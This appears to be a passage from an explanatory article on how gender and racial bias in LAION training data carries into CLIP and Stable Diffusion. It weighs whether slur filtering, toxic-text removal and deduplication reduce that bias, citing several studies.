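Bias in the models closely matched bias in the data. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias between words, depending on the test pictures, and 63% and 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Those versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the researchers assumed that the words appear with women and men there in proportions similar to those in the data they had measured.

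These percentages mean that the share of women pictured with each word predicts fairly well which words a model associates with women. They don't show that balancing the pictures would remove 60% to 70% of the bias, because Girrbach and colleagues didn't retrain a model on balanced data. Something else that varies with the gender balance could explain part of the match.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The captions did differ by race, however. In images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, people who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the dataset overall, and people who looked Black about one and a half times as common. White and East Asian people were less common. Captions for people who looked Middle Eastern also had negative wording most often.

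### Why most gender bias would probably survive a slur filter

If gender bias mainly follows such ordinary combinations of words and people, removing slurs should leave most of it in place. This is an inference from the figures above, and Girrbach and colleagues did not test it.

Suppose 100,000 captions contain "nurse" and have pictures of only women or only men, and 80,000 of those pictures show women. If one caption in 10,000 contains a slur, a perfect filter removes ten pairs. Even if all ten show women, the share of women changes only from 80% to

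79,990 / 99,990 = 79.998%

If slurs were 100 times as common, the share of women would still be 79.8%. A team would have to delete 60,000 pictures of women to bring it down to 50%. A slur filter would also leave most of the captions that connect Middle Eastern people with crime, since words such as "arrested" aren't slurs.

The same reasoning suggests that filtering has a much larger effect on what the model learns about the slur itself. If a slur appears in 5,000 captions, nearly all with pictures of one group, removing all of them removes most of what CLIP could learn about the connection. But if a filter finds a random 80% of them, nearly all of the remaining 1,000 still pair the slur with that group. Nobody knows how many such examples CLIP needs to learn the connection.

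Removing captions that use a slur for people, while keeping those that quote historical signs, could weaken the model's association between the slur and people more than removing the same number of captions at random.

Girrbach and colleagues note that bias can spread between words that often appear together. If many captions combine a slur with "lazy", a model might associate "lazy" with the group it targets even when the slur is absent. Simple counts of words and people wouldn't show this.

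### Evidence from text that filtering can reduce stereotypes

The best evidence that slur filters may have more than a small effect on broader bias comes from a retraining experiment on text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small language models on text that included books, subtitles and transcripts of speech to children. Classifiers labeled 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful.

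To measure bias, the researchers gave the models sentences that differed in whether they expressed or contradicted a stereotype, and counted how often the models favored the stereotype. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

Removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced this bias and slightly hurt the model's language ability. As a check, the researchers removed the same number of harmless sentences from the original text. This hurt language ability by a similar amount but reduced bias much less, so having less text doesn't explain the drop in bias. A small part of the training data can therefore have a large effect on stereotypes.

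They also had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences introduced the language model's own style and biases. Recaptioning pairs with slurs instead of deleting them may also reduce bias less than expected. The two methods differ, though, because a captioning model describes the image and doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the old caption.

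The experiment has limits as evidence about slurs. The filter removed about ten times as large a share of the text as pysentimiento flagged among the captions in LAION-2B-en, and most of the removed sentences probably contained no ethnic slur. Toxicity classifiers also flag many harmless sentences about frequently insulted groups, so the filter may have reduced bias partly by removing text about these groups. To test this, Trhlik and colleagues would have had to remove harmless sentences about the same groups, not just any harmless sentences. They also tested only small text models and recommend checking promising methods on larger ones.

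### When removing data makes bias worse

Filtering doesn't always reduce bias. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Models tended to be more biased when developers had used sophisticated filters to improve performance on standard tests. Those filters don't target slurs, and the comparison doesn't prove that they caused the bias. Still, developers can't treat good test results as a sign that filtering made a model fairer.

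Removing near-duplicates can also affect fairness, even though it seems neutral. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examines CLIP-style models trained on versions of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. The standard method finds images with similar embeddings and keeps only some of them. Models trained on the remaining images were less fair on some measures. The researchers changed the rule for which images to keep so that it favored underrepresented groups. This improved fairness compared with the standard method and left performance on ordinary tests about the same.

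DALL·E 2's filter removed many pictures of women, and a slur filter based on embeddings could have side effects this large if nobody reviews what it removes. A team that wants to know whether its slur filter reduced bias therefore has to compare models trained with and without it, and test each on slurs, on prompts for hateful images, and on ordinary requests that mention no group.
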